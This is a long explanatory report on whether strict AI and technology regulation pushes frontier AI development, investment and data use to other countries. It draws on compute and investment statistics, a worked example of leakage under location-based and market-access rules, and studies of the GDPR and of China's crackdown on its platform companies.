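# Does AI Regulation Move Frontier Development Elsewhere, and Does That Matter for Safety?

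## Where frontier AI is built and how a law could move it

Regulatory flight is the movement of a business activity out of a jurisdiction because of that jurisdiction's rules. In debates about artificial intelligence, the phrase refers to the warning that strict laws on the most advanced AI will push the work to places with weaker laws and leave the world no safer. Opponents of AI rules use this warning most, but supporters of regulation raised it early. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, reporting duties and perhaps licences for the developers of the most capable models. Its 24 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, listed flight as an open problem and wrote that such a regime "could prove counterproductive if it incentivises AI companies to move their activities" to places with lighter rules. They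 did not estimate how likely that was.

"Activities" covers many things. An investor who funds a start-up in London instead of Paris has moved an activity, and so has a developer that builds its next data centre on another continent, but the two moves differ greatly in cost and in their consequences for safety. Testing the warning therefore requires identifying what moved in each case. Because a country can only drive out work it already has, it also requires knowing where that work is done now.

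### Where the work is now

Frontier development, meaning the research and training that produce the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, happens almost entirely in the United States and China. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and two from all of Europe. Staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, pick the models by hand, so the list is not a complete count, and many of the models on it were never at the frontier. Companies made 87 of the 95 models, including 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 11 from the Chinese company Alibaba.

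Model counts are a poor guide to which models are best. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the top American model, made by Anthropic, led the best Chinese model by just 2.7% in March 2026. TIME reports an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese language models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. This lag is easier to interpret than the percentage, and it is more useful for judging the warning that regulation will drive development elsewhere, because it measures how far behind the next-best location is.

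Compute, the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run models, is distributed more unevenly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share seems to be growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026 (何, 2026).

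A country's share of AI chips is only a rough measure of its share of frontier training, though. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than frontier labs. Poleg measured training more directly by adding up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database, and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. A chip may also be used by a country other than the one it is in. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented from abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

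Private money is the most concentrated of all. Stanford HAI counted $344.7 billion of private investment in AI companies in 2025, of which $285.9 billion, or 83%, went to American companies. European companies got $20.9 billion and Chinese ones $12.4 billion. The Chinese figure understates total investment because it excludes state investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. California companies received $218 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). That is about 63% of the world total, so a California law reaches more AI capital than a national law could in any country outside the United States. Investment has kept growing. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) puts American venture deals for the first nine months of 2026 at $515.8 billion, with 82.7% of that in AI, although its count and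 Stanford's may not cover the same deals.

The warning about flight therefore applies mainly to the United States (with its states) and China, because only they host enough frontier training for a strict law to drive much of it out. European politicians worry about flight too, but their countries stand to lose mostly investment, start-ups and early access to products, plus any frontier work that might have come later.

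### What can move, and at what cost

Capital moves most easily because nobody has to relocate. An investor can make the next investment in another country, and a founder who has not yet hired anyone can register the company in whichever country looks best. Existing companies stay where they are. The effect shows up slowly and is hard to see because it consists of firms that never appear in the country that passed the law.

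A headquarters is harder to define, because the word can mean either a company's legal address or the building where its managers work. The legal address is easy to change, and changing it doesn't require moving any engineers. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* reports that companies that wanted to leave Delaware, the traditional legal home of American corporations, needed the consent of every shareholder until 2022 and have since needed only a simple majority. Tesla and SpaceX have moved their incorporation to Texas, and Dropbox is going to Nevada. The same article notes that managers, shareholders and the need to do business in large markets still tie firms to a place.

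Headquarters are also a poor guide to where a firm does its work, so a headquarters leaving a country is almost no evidence that training is leaving too. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries hold a position in each. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, while operations in Switzerland account for one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while operations in Vietnam account for four.

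Staff are harder to move than paperwork. People have families, leases and visas, and a research team that loses half its members in a relocation may end up worse off than if it had stayed and complied with the law. But the number of new people arriving can change quickly. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. The country had no general federal AI statute in those years, so strict AI regulation is an unlikely explanation. If researchers later avoid a place with a new AI law, the law might not be the reason.

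The largest spending is on training and compute. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of data centres in different countries and found that how quickly a site starts running matters more than any other factor. Chips make up most of the expense and cost roughly the same worldwide, so differences in land and labour costs hardly matter. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled.

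That gives a rough yardstick for AI laws. If building abroad would let a developer avoid a safety law but take a year longer, the move would pay only if complying cost more than about 5% of the data centre's value. Leading sites are much larger than the one in the model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, as having 200,000 chips, a hardware cost of $7 billion and a power draw of 300 megawatts. At that scale, a year's delay would cost roughly $1.5 billion, if the loss grows in proportion to size. Few paperwork or testing duties would cost nearly that much. Planning law and queues for the electricity grid could plausibly shift more compute than an AI safety law would, because they delay construction. In the same model, the United States shares the top rank with the United Arab Emirates, but a one-year delay drops it to fifth, behind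 the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

A developer can also move a training run without building anything. Most frontier developers rent the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and a team in one country can run a job on machines in another. At frontier scale, however, there is little spare capacity to rent abroad. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together have less computing power than the cluster Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Even a company willing to go to China would find little capacity there. Cottier's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026) puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. American export controls on chips add a legal obstacle for a developer that wants to leave the United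 States.

Finally, a company can move its product, by offering a model in one market and withholding it from another or releasing it there months later. Withholding a release costs the company little beyond lost sales, and the company can quickly reverse the decision. The research, staff and training stay where they were, so a withheld release is weak evidence that development is leaving, even if the company publicizes it heavily.

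### What a company escapes by moving

Whether a move frees a company from a law depends on what triggers the law. A location-based rule applies to activity inside the jurisdiction. A market-access rule applies to anyone who sells or offers a product there, wherever they made it.

An invented company, Larkspur, trains its models in country A and sells them only in country B. Country A requires a security inspection before anyone trains a large model within its borders, which is a location-based rule. Country B requires anyone who offers a model to its residents to test it first for dangerous capabilities, which is a market-access rule. Country C has no AI rules.

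| What Larkspur does | A's inspection rule | B's testing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Moves its headquarters to C | Still applies | Still applies |
| Moves its training to C | No longer applies | Still applies |
| Stops selling in B | Still applies | No longer applies |

If Larkspur trains in C to avoid the inspection, it is practising regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging where an activity takes place so that weaker rules apply. Many such decisions together produce leakage, the share of a regulated activity that moves beyond a rule's reach because of the rule. Suppose developers would have carried out 20 large training runs in A next year, but the inspection rule cuts the number to 14. If two of the missing six take place in C and developers abandon the other four, leakage is two in 20, or 10%. The 30% drop in A matters to someone worried about A's economy, but the 10% is the relevant figure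 for anyone concerned about dangerous training escaping oversight.

The table also shows why Anderljung and colleagues suggested market-access rules as a remedy for companies moving away. People are unlikely to emigrate to use a different model, and companies want to sell to them where they are. Larkspur can train wherever it likes, but B's rule still applies to what it sells there. A large market's rules can also affect products sold elsewhere. If Larkspur later sells in ten countries, one tested version may be cheaper than several different ones, and customers everywhere would then get the model that B's law required. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, because companies often follow European Union standards worldwide.

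The effect occurs only when companies cannot afford to skip the market and the product is hard to split into versions. If Larkspur can switch off one feature for users in B at little cost, B's rule changes only what B's residents get.

Rules on sale also miss models that are never sold, and this gap matters more for frontier AI than for most products. Anderljung and colleagues argued that licences for release alone may not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release and developers may use a model internally without ever putting it on wide sale. B can require evidence about security during training as a condition of sale, which covers training in C for any model Larkspur wants to sell in B. But if Larkspur trains a model in C and keeps it for its own research, B's sales rules don't apply. Rules on development itself would cover that case, but they are also the rules a company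 can most directly escape by moving. How much a given amount of leakage would add to global risk is a separate calculation.

### Evidence from polluting industries

Economists have tested a similar warning about factories, known as the pollution haven hypothesis. The US Clean Air Act makes a good test because, from the 1970s, it regulated polluters more strictly in counties whose air failed federal standards than it did the same kinds of factory elsewhere. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) found that between 1972 and 1987 the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output in polluting industries, relative to the other counties. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) found that the Act led the American multinationals it regulated to increase their foreign output by 9% and their foreign assets by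 5.3%, though the heavily regulated firms showed no special preference for developing countries. So firms do respond to rules by producing elsewhere. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017), a review of this literature, concluded that the effects are small compared with other influences on location, such as transport costs, skilled workers and money already invested in a site.

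It is unclear whether AI developers are more or less likely than factories to relocate. Sunk capital and scarce staff tie them to a place at least as firmly as they tie a steelworks. But many factories also stay because they need to be near their customers, and AI companies have little need for that because sending a model across a border costs almost nothing.

### Why a fall in one place does not prove a move

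Greenstone's figures are relative. They come from a version of difference-in-differences, which estimates a law's effect by comparing the change in a regulated group with the change in a similar unregulated group. Suppose country A passes an AI law, and yearly investment in its AI companies falls from $10 billion to $9 billion. In the similar country C, which passes no law, investment rises from $10 billion to $11 billion. Without the law, A would presumably have gained $1 billion as C did, so the estimated effect is −1 − (+1) = −$2 billion, twice the fall seen in A alone. The estimate depends on the assumption that A would otherwise have followed the same path as C. If a recession hit only A that year, the estimate would include the recession's effect as well as the law's.

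Even if the assumption holds, the estimate does not show where the money went, because two different histories fit the same four numbers. In the first, both countries would have reached $11 billion without A's law, which prevented $2 billion of investment in A and moved none of it elsewhere. In the second, both would have reached $10.5 billion, but the law reduced investment in A by $1.5 billion, of which $0.5 billion moved to C and $1 billion was not invested anywhere. The $2 billion estimate is too large in the second history because it counts that $0.5 billion twice, once as a fall in A and again as a rise in C. Leakage is zero in the first history and about 5% in the second.

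Telling them apart requires evidence that tracks particular investors or firms across the border, as Hanna did with multinationals. Such evidence is scarce for technology laws. Several of the best-known studies of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, compare Europe with the United States or other countries, and they most clearly measure a European shortfall.

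## Europe's data protection law: investment, new apps and data use

Arguments that European rules drive technology abroad often rest on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. ITIF (2025), a think tank in Washington, wrote that European technology firms had since lost 26% of their venture capital investment relative to American firms. A careful study also found a 26% fall, but in the number of deals, and its data ended in April 2019. Other researchers have measured the law's effects on apps, stored data and computing, but very few tracked whether anything moved to another country.

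### What the law requires and whom it covers

The GDPR lets a firm process personal data only if it has a legal basis, such as consent, a contract, a legal duty or the firm's "legitimate interest". Personal data means any information about an identifiable person. People can ask for a copy of the data a firm holds on them and ask the firm to correct, transfer or erase it. The firm must keep the data secure, record what it does with the data and report breaches quickly. Regulators can fine the firm up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law requires safeguards "appropriate" to the risk and the cost but doesn't specify them. A young company in 2018 therefore could not be sure what compliance would involve.

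The GDPR is both a location-based rule and a market-access rule. It covers firms established in the EU, even if all their customers live elsewhere, and foreign firms that offer goods or services to people in the EU. A start-up that moves from Berlin to Austin and keeps its German customers therefore stays under the law for those customers' data. Moving frees it from the law only for customers outside Europe, which could help a company that sells mostly to Americans a lot but doesn't help one that sells only in Europe.

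The EU adopted the law in April 2016, but regulators could not enforce it until 25 May 2018. Despite two years' notice, only 10% of firms in a survey cited by Demirer and colleagues expected to comply before that month. Many of the large platforms that small developers depend on also announced their own new terms around the deadline. Because these changes were concentrated around the deadline, economists can compare the periods before and after May 2018, and use firms outside Europe to estimate what would have happened without the law. This method is called difference-in-differences.

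American firms are an imperfect comparison group because those with European users have to obey the GDPR too. Demirer and colleagues list a 2020 study of American app start-ups, by Kircher and Foerderer, among the evidence that the law reduced venture funding. If the law hurt both groups, the gap between Europe and the United States understates the total damage. The gap is still the right measure for studying relocation, because a cost that arises in both Berlin and Austin gives a founder no reason to choose one over the other. Double counting diverted deals, however, makes the estimate overstate the damage.

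### Venture investment

The first estimate appeared within six months. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared start-ups in 24 EU countries with American ones from July 2017 to September 2018. Relative to the United States, Europe had 17.6% fewer deals a week, and the average deal raised 39.6% less. Together these figures imply a drop of about half, and ITIF (2018) reported that venture capital invested in EU technology firms had fallen "by more than 50 percent". The estimate rested on about four months of data from after the law took effect. A few very large deals can also swing the average. The mean deal in the sample was worth about $22 million, but the median European deal was worth only $1.42 million.

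The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, appeared in *Marketing Science* in 2021 and covers a much longer period. Jia, Jin and Wagman used deals from January 2014 to April 2019 from two commercial databases, Crunchbase and VentureXpert. After May 2018, European start-ups closed 26.1% fewer deals a month than they would have if they had kept pace with American ones. The effects after the law's adoption in 2016 were much smaller. In its summary, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the publisher, INFORMS, reported a shortfall of about 31% for start-ups that depend heavily on data and 30.3% for those up to three years old, with a larger effect in the first six months than in the next six.

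If the GDPR were the cause, one would expect larger falls among young and data-heavy firms. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, also compared Europe with a group of other countries that included Canada, Israel and India. They found a similarly large gap, so a boom confined to the United States cannot be the whole explanation. Another shock confined to Europe could still have produced both gaps. The European sample includes Britain, which was negotiating its exit from the EU during those years.

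Three of these economists and a colleague then studied which investors accounted for the decline in investment, in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The paper has changed a good deal between versions, and figures from different versions are not interchangeable. The June 2025 draft uses 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019. In that draft, the number of European deals with an American lead investor fell by 20.6% after the GDPR took effect, relative to American deals with a European lead investor. European deals with a European lead investor fell by 13.0% relative to American deals with an American lead investor.

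Jia and colleagues call the 13.0% fall statistically insignificant in the text of the draft. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary for general readers, likewise reports no significant decline among European investors. However, the draft's results table marks the same figure as significant at the 10% level. It also shows an 8.8% fall in rounds with only European investors, which is significant at the stricter 5% level. The draft is therefore poor evidence that Europeans did not retreat, though it does provide good evidence that Americans retreated further.

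American investors led fewer rounds in Europe but joined more of the rounds that European investors led, perhaps because a local partner could better judge the legal risk. The shortfall in European deals involving American investors reached 26% in the first ten months but had shrunk to about 15% by the end of 2019. The data end there because the pandemic would have obscured any later effect, so they cannot support ITIF's claim about the years up to 2025.

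Jia and colleagues estimate in their June 2025 draft that the loss of American investment is $1.58 billion a year. ITIF calculates that the gap between European and American venture investment totaled $1.21 trillion between 2015 and 2024, or about $121 billion a year. The lost American investment would account for a little over 1% of that gap. The $1.58 billion is only a rough figure because the draft's summary statistics are inconsistent. They show more money in European rounds led by Americans than in all the European rounds that Americans joined, which is impossible.

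The current version of the paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), keeps the title but changes the method and some of the authors. It uses a triple-difference design, which compares the Europe–America gap in industries that depend on data with the same gap in industries that depend on it less. If financing rounds in Europe fell relative to the United States by 28% in data-heavy industries and by 10% in other industries, the method would attribute only the extra fall to the GDPR, which is 20% because 0.72 divided by 0.90 is 0.80. The estimate therefore excludes the effects of anything that hit all European start-ups alike, such as Brexit or slow growth, but also any harm the GDPR did to every industry equally.

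On this measure, rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in the exposed European industries. That is close to the 20.6% in the June draft, but the two figures measure different things and cover different sets of deals, so the 19.2% is not an update of the older figure.

The current version also comes closer to showing that money moved. Jin and colleagues followed established investors over time and controlled for how many rounds each one led or financed alone in a given quarter. After May 2018, a smaller share of those rounds went to exposed European industries. The investors were evidently still making deals and making more of them elsewhere, either in America or in European industries that handle less data.

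According to a chart in NBER's summary, American investors' deals in Europe fell from around 80 a month in 2014 to about 50 after the GDPR, while their deals in the United States rose from about 200 to about 350. Even if all 30 lost European deals had moved to the United States, they would explain only about a fifth of the rise there.

In 2021, Jia and colleagues concluded from the investment results that strict rules hurt a country more if it relies on foreign investors, and that a country that exports capital may gain when others tighten their rules, because its money stays at home. They likened this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by keeping its own rules lax even if all would be better off with strict ones. Governments have not behaved that way so far. Demirer and colleagues cite a count of 157 countries with data privacy laws by early 2022, many of them passed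 after the GDPR and modeled on it, though the count does not measure how strict those laws are.

### New apps

The number of new apps fell more than investment did. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number available peaked at 2.8 million in late 2017 and fell by almost a million by the end of 2018. The rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

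The departures probably did little harm, because few people used the apps. Developers know how much their existing apps earn, so when a law raises the cost of keeping an app in the store, they withdraw it only if its earnings no longer cover that cost. Most apps in that position will have hardly any users. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one of them described pulling several small apps to limit the legal risk.

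The loss of new apps matters more, because nobody knows in advance which ones will succeed. If developers could predict failures, they would cancel only those apps, and halving the number of launches would hardly change the number of popular apps. If success were random, the number of popular apps would halve too. Janßen and colleagues found a pattern close to the random case. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year of launch fell nearly as much as the number of launches, so the missing apps included many that people would have used. Using a model of the app market, the researchers estimate that fewer launches would eventually cut the total benefit to users by 32% and total usage by 30.6%. These simulated long-run figures depend on how well the remaining apps can replace the missing ones.

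Part of the measured fall could have been an artefact of how the researchers found new apps. They used Google's lists of similar apps and found only 44% of apps in the quarter of their launch, so the most recent groups always looked too small. The fall remained when they compared groups of apps at the same age, for example by counting only those found within one quarter of launch.

It is harder to be sure that the GDPR caused all of the drop in launches and all of the departures. The law covers any app with European users, wherever its developer lives, so the study has almost no unaffected apps to compare against and relies mainly on timing. Launches began falling in the second half of 2017, before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, which is plausible for products that earn money over several years, but a maturing market would produce much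 the same pattern. Launches on Apple's store also fell by about half, so a change in Google's policies is unlikely to explain the drop in launches. However, the Apple data record only when apps arrived, so a clean-up by Google could still account for some of the departures.

The app study is evidence that products were lost, not that developers relocated. A developer in California who serves Europeans has the same duties under the law as one in Munich, so moving would not have saved most of these apps. One in eleven of the German developers had finished an app and then chosen not to launch it, which may hurt users but causes no leakage.

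### Stored data and computing

Demirer and colleagues studied established firms. They used records from one of the world's largest cloud providers to compare about 16,000 European firms with about as many American firms of similar size in the same industries. The main analysis runs from July 2015 to March 2020. Relative to the American firms, European firms stored about 12% less data in the first year after the GDPR took effect and about 23% less in the second, when they also used about 14% less computing time. (The published figures are log differences of 12.9%, 25.7% and 15.4%.) European firms may still have stored more data each year, but with slower growth than the American firms.

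The 15.4% fall in computing was among firms running websites, logistics and accounts, so it has no direct bearing on frontier training. The GDPR contains little about computing, but Demirer and colleagues explain the fall by showing that firms use data and computing together. When the price of data rises by 10% relative to the price of computing, firms change the ratio of data to computing by only 3% to 4%. A firm that keeps less data has less to process, so it also buys less computing. The fall in computing also makes it unlikely that firms were merely deleting files they never used, because that would not have changed their computing needs.

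Demirer and colleagues used these changes to estimate what the law cost firms. The extra cost of data came from security work, customers' requests and the risk of fines, and did not show up in the cloud provider's prices, which did not rise in Europe relative to America. The researchers calculated that data would have to become 22.4% more expensive, on average, for firms to change their mix of data and computing as they did. They then calculated how much that increase added to firms' total production costs.

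| | Rise in cost of data | Rise in cost of data and computing combined | Share of the combined cost in the firm's total | Rise in production costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 5.32% | 11.8% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 3.28% | 5.0% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 2.47% | 3.1% | 0.08% |

The rise in the cost of data has a much smaller effect on firms' total production costs, for two reasons. First, data make up only 23% of what firms spend on data and computing, so a 22.4% rise in the cost of data raises the combined cost by 3.9% on average. Second, data and computing together are a small part of what a firm spends. For software firms, they make up 11.8% of costs, so a 5.32% rise in their combined cost raises total costs by about 0.6%. Firms can therefore store much less data while their costs rise very little. Across all the European firms in these industries, the rise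 in production costs still adds up to an estimated €18.1 billion a year.

Few software companies would change countries to save 0.62% of their running costs, yet investors backed away from European start-ups. The two findings are compatible because Demirer and colleagues measured only costs that rise with the amount of data. They left out one-off and fixed costs, such as hiring a data protection officer, which are hardest to bear for a company with six employees. Even the variable cost of data rose more for small firms, by about 29% for the smallest and 14% for the largest. Investors in a new company also consider the risk that regulators will later rule against its whole business model, which an established firm's cloud costs don't reflect. The sample also leaves out companies that never started, since it contains only firms that were already steady customers of the provider before the law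 took effect.

The study has weak points. Firms might have moved their data to another cloud provider or to their own machines, though they probably didn't, because the results hold up among firms that used only this provider and among start-ups, which rarely own servers. If the GDPR is the cause, the effect should be larger in countries with stricter regulators. Stored data did fall by 6.3 percentage points more in those countries, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

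### Market concentration and privacy

Some of the business that small European firms lost may have gone to larger firms in the same market. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, describes a study by one research group that found 27,000 leading websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers in Europe by 15%. The same group found a 12% fall in page views and online sales recorded through Adobe's software. Visitors who refuse tracking also disappear from these records, so the true fall may be smaller. Demirer and colleagues cite two studies that found the online advertising market became more concentrated after the GDPR. Websites that want fewer suppliers and less legal risk have reason to keep the biggest ones. Janßen and colleagues note that the drop in the use of outside suppliers was temporary.

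Market concentration makes it harder to infer from a shortfall in European firms or investment that business has moved elsewhere. If a small advertising firm in Paris closes and Google takes over its customers, Europe has one firm fewer and an American company has more revenue, but nobody has moved. An investor may then avoid the next Parisian advertising start-up because Google has become harder to compete with. The deal counts would look the same if the investor had avoided Paris because of the law and funded a rival in Texas.

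None of these studies puts a value on privacy, and some of the losses they record are changes the law was meant to bring about, such as companies holding less personal data. Apps also became less intrusive after 2018, although Janßen and colleagues attribute part of that to an older trend. In their data, an app that closed because it could no longer sell its users' locations counts as a lost product, though many Europeans would call its closure a success. The cost estimates can therefore show that the GDPR was expensive for some firms, but not that it left Europe worse off.

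### What crossed the border

In the clearest case of a company placing activity beyond the GDPR's reach, Facebook changed its users' contracts without relocating. Until 2018, users outside the United States and Canada had contracts with Facebook's Irish subsidiary. The GDPR covers firms established in the EU whatever their customers' nationality, so it would have protected users in Brazil and India too. In April 2018 Facebook confirmed that it would move the contracts of users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to its American parent company. The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR* reported that these users would no longer be able to complain to the Irish regulator or sue in Irish courts, and that American law gave weaker protection to some kinds of data, such as browsing history.

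Facebook said that it applied the same privacy protections everywhere, and that it made the change because EU law requires specific wording in privacy notices. If it was nonetheless trying to avoid the GDPR, this was regulatory arbitrage. About 1.5 billion of the 1.9 billion users with Irish contracts were no longer covered by the law. No jobs are known to have moved. An Irish official knew of no plan to shrink Facebook's presence in the country, where it was trying to hire more than 100 people. Silicon Republic's *Facebook’s Irish operations won’t be affected by GDPR decision* reported the company's statement that its work in Dublin would continue as before. LinkedIn made the same change to its contracts that May. Neither company could have removed its European users from the law's coverage this way, because the market-access part of the law would have applied whichever subsidiary held the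 contract.

Facebook's case shows that leakage can happen without relocation. Most of the users the law would have covered were outside its reach before it took effect, but a government that watched only for departing offices would have missed this.

The large studies are much less informative about movement. Demirer and colleagues excluded every firm that used data centres on both sides of the Atlantic to keep the comparison clean, since only some of a multinational's data fall under the GDPR. But multinationals could most easily shift data, computing or staff between continents, and the researchers acknowledge that leaving them out may understate the law's overall effect. They found no difference between European and American firms in how likely they were to become multinationals after the GDPR. This is mild evidence against a wave of expansion abroad, but it does not rule out moves by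 companies that were already multinational.

The agreements that internet networks sign to exchange traffic offer another indirect test. If data-heavy business had left Europe quickly, networks would have had reason to end some of these agreements or sign fewer new ones. Zhuo and colleagues, in a 2021 study that Demirer and colleagues cite, found no short-run effect of the GDPR on the agreements that networks made or ended. The test would miss a gradual departure, and a company can change its legal home or its investors without changing where its traffic flows.

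Evidence from drug trials hints that activity lost to regulation may not move elsewhere. *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the abstract of a study that compared drug companies by how much they had relied on European trial sites before the GDPR. The companies that had relied on those sites more started fewer trials, enrolled fewer patients and used fewer sites. If those counts cover each company's trials worldwide, as the design suggests, the companies did not fully replace their European trials with trials in other countries.

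European start-ups move abroad, and research suggests that venture capital plays a large role in why. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness for the European Commission found that close to 30% of Europe's "unicorns", start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion, moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021, most of them to the United States. Draghi links these moves to founders seeking American funding and growth in the American market, and he also blames European regulation for holding young companies back. But the GDPR took effect about ten years into that period, so it cannot have started the pattern.

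Venture capital is much scarcer in the EU than in the United States. According to Jia and colleagues' June 2025 draft, annual venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11. A European company that needs a few hundred million dollars to expand often has to find American investors, who also bring contacts and a route to an American stock market listing. In a 2023 survey, more than 80% of European fund managers strongly agreed that Europe needs more activity from global investors to finance companies at that stage.

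The GDPR could add to this migration indirectly by making American investors less willing to lead funding rounds in Europe, which would give founders who want their backing another reason to move to the United States. Jia and colleagues conjecture that this will happen over time. However, their data record where investors and start-ups were when a deal closed, and they did not use them to track whether companies later moved. The deals most affected were also with companies that had never raised venture capital before, whereas Draghi's unicorns moved during or after years of growth. To test the link, researchers would need to check whether start-ups that lost an American investor after May 2018 left Europe more often than similar start-ups that kept theirs.

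## Platform regulation in China and Europe

Europe was short of venture capital long before the GDPR, so the law's effects there may not show how regulation would affect a country with a large technology industry. China had such an industry when its government began a regulatory crackdown on the country's biggest internet companies in late 2020. The European Union has since restricted some of the same business practices through its Digital Markets Act, but most of the companies that law regulates are American and develop their AI mainly outside Europe.

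### China's crackdown

In November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, Chinese authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments and lending company affiliated with Alibaba. Ant had expected to raise more than $34 billion, a record at the time. In December the Communist Party announced tougher antitrust enforcement to stop the "disorderly expansion of capital", as Marco Colino recounts in *The Incursion of Antitrust into China’s Platform Economy*. Several agencies then pursued different policies, though people often describe them as a single "tech crackdown".

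| Date | What the authorities did | Type of policy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Halted Ant's listing | Financial regulation |
| February 2021 | Put antitrust guidelines for platforms into effect | Antitrust |
| April 2021 | Fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) | Antitrust |
| July 2021 | Removed DiDi's ride-hailing app from app stores, days after its New York listing | Data security |
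| July 2021 | Banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects | Education |
| October 2021 | Fined the delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan | Antitrust |

Of China's measures, only the antitrust ones resemble what Europe has done to platforms. The tutoring ban abolished a line of business. Alibaba, by contrast, paid a fine of 4% of a year's sales for forcing merchants to sell only on its site, and it continued to operate. The antitrust guidelines restricted such exclusive deals, discriminatory pricing, favouring a platform's own products, and buying or investing in other firms. The investment limits mattered to start-ups because platforms had financed many of them. Tencent cut its stake in the online retailer JD.com from 17% to 2.3% in December 2021, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, closed its strategic investment department a month later.

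These companies could not have escaped regulation by moving their headquarters, because their shoppers, merchants and drivers were in China, but investors could leave more easily.

### Venture funding after the antitrust guidelines

Some investors expected the antitrust rules to help start-ups. Bloomberg Businessweek's *China Comes For Its Tech Giants* (2021) quoted Zhou Xiang of China Renaissance, an investment firm, who had seen venture capitalists drop deals for fear that a tech giant would enter the same market. He thought the rules had eased that fear. But Rong, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, found that less venture capital went into the affected markets and fewer start-ups entered them.

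*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, the economists' own summary of their study, compares Chinese start-ups across 168 industries. Six large platforms already had a strong presence in 41 of these industries, through their own businesses or companies they had invested in, and the other 127 served as the comparison group. Monthly investments in the exposed industries fell by 22.66% relative to the others, and the number of new firms fell by 17.37%. Seed and other early funding accounted for most of the fall in investment. The investment counts exclude the platforms' own investments, so other investors must have become more cautious too.

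An earlier draft, *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, 2023), gives the averages behind the estimates.

| Monthly average per industry | Year before the guidelines | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Investments, 41 exposed industries | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| Investments, 127 other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 |
| New firms, 41 exposed industries | 5.91 | 2.90 |
| New firms, 127 other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 |

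Investment in the exposed industries hardly changed, so most of the relative fall comes from growth in the other industries. Multiplying each average by the number of industries shows that investments across the whole sample rose by about a quarter. If some investors switched from food delivery to factory software, the estimate counts those deals twice, even though China lost no investment.

The number of new firms fell in both groups, either because something else was discouraging founders everywhere or because the databases did not yet include the newest companies. The guidelines can explain only the extra fall in the exposed industries.

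The whole sample, from February 2020 to January 2022, falls within the pandemic, which affected some industries more than others. Games, deliveries and online lessons boomed in 2020, and a return to normal in 2021 could look like damage from regulation. The timing counts against this explanation, because the gap in investment first appeared in February 2021. There was no measurable gap before then, even after Ant's listing was halted in November 2020. The fall in new firms first became clear in April 2021, the month of Alibaba's fine, so the figures probably reflect the whole antitrust campaign, not just the guidelines.

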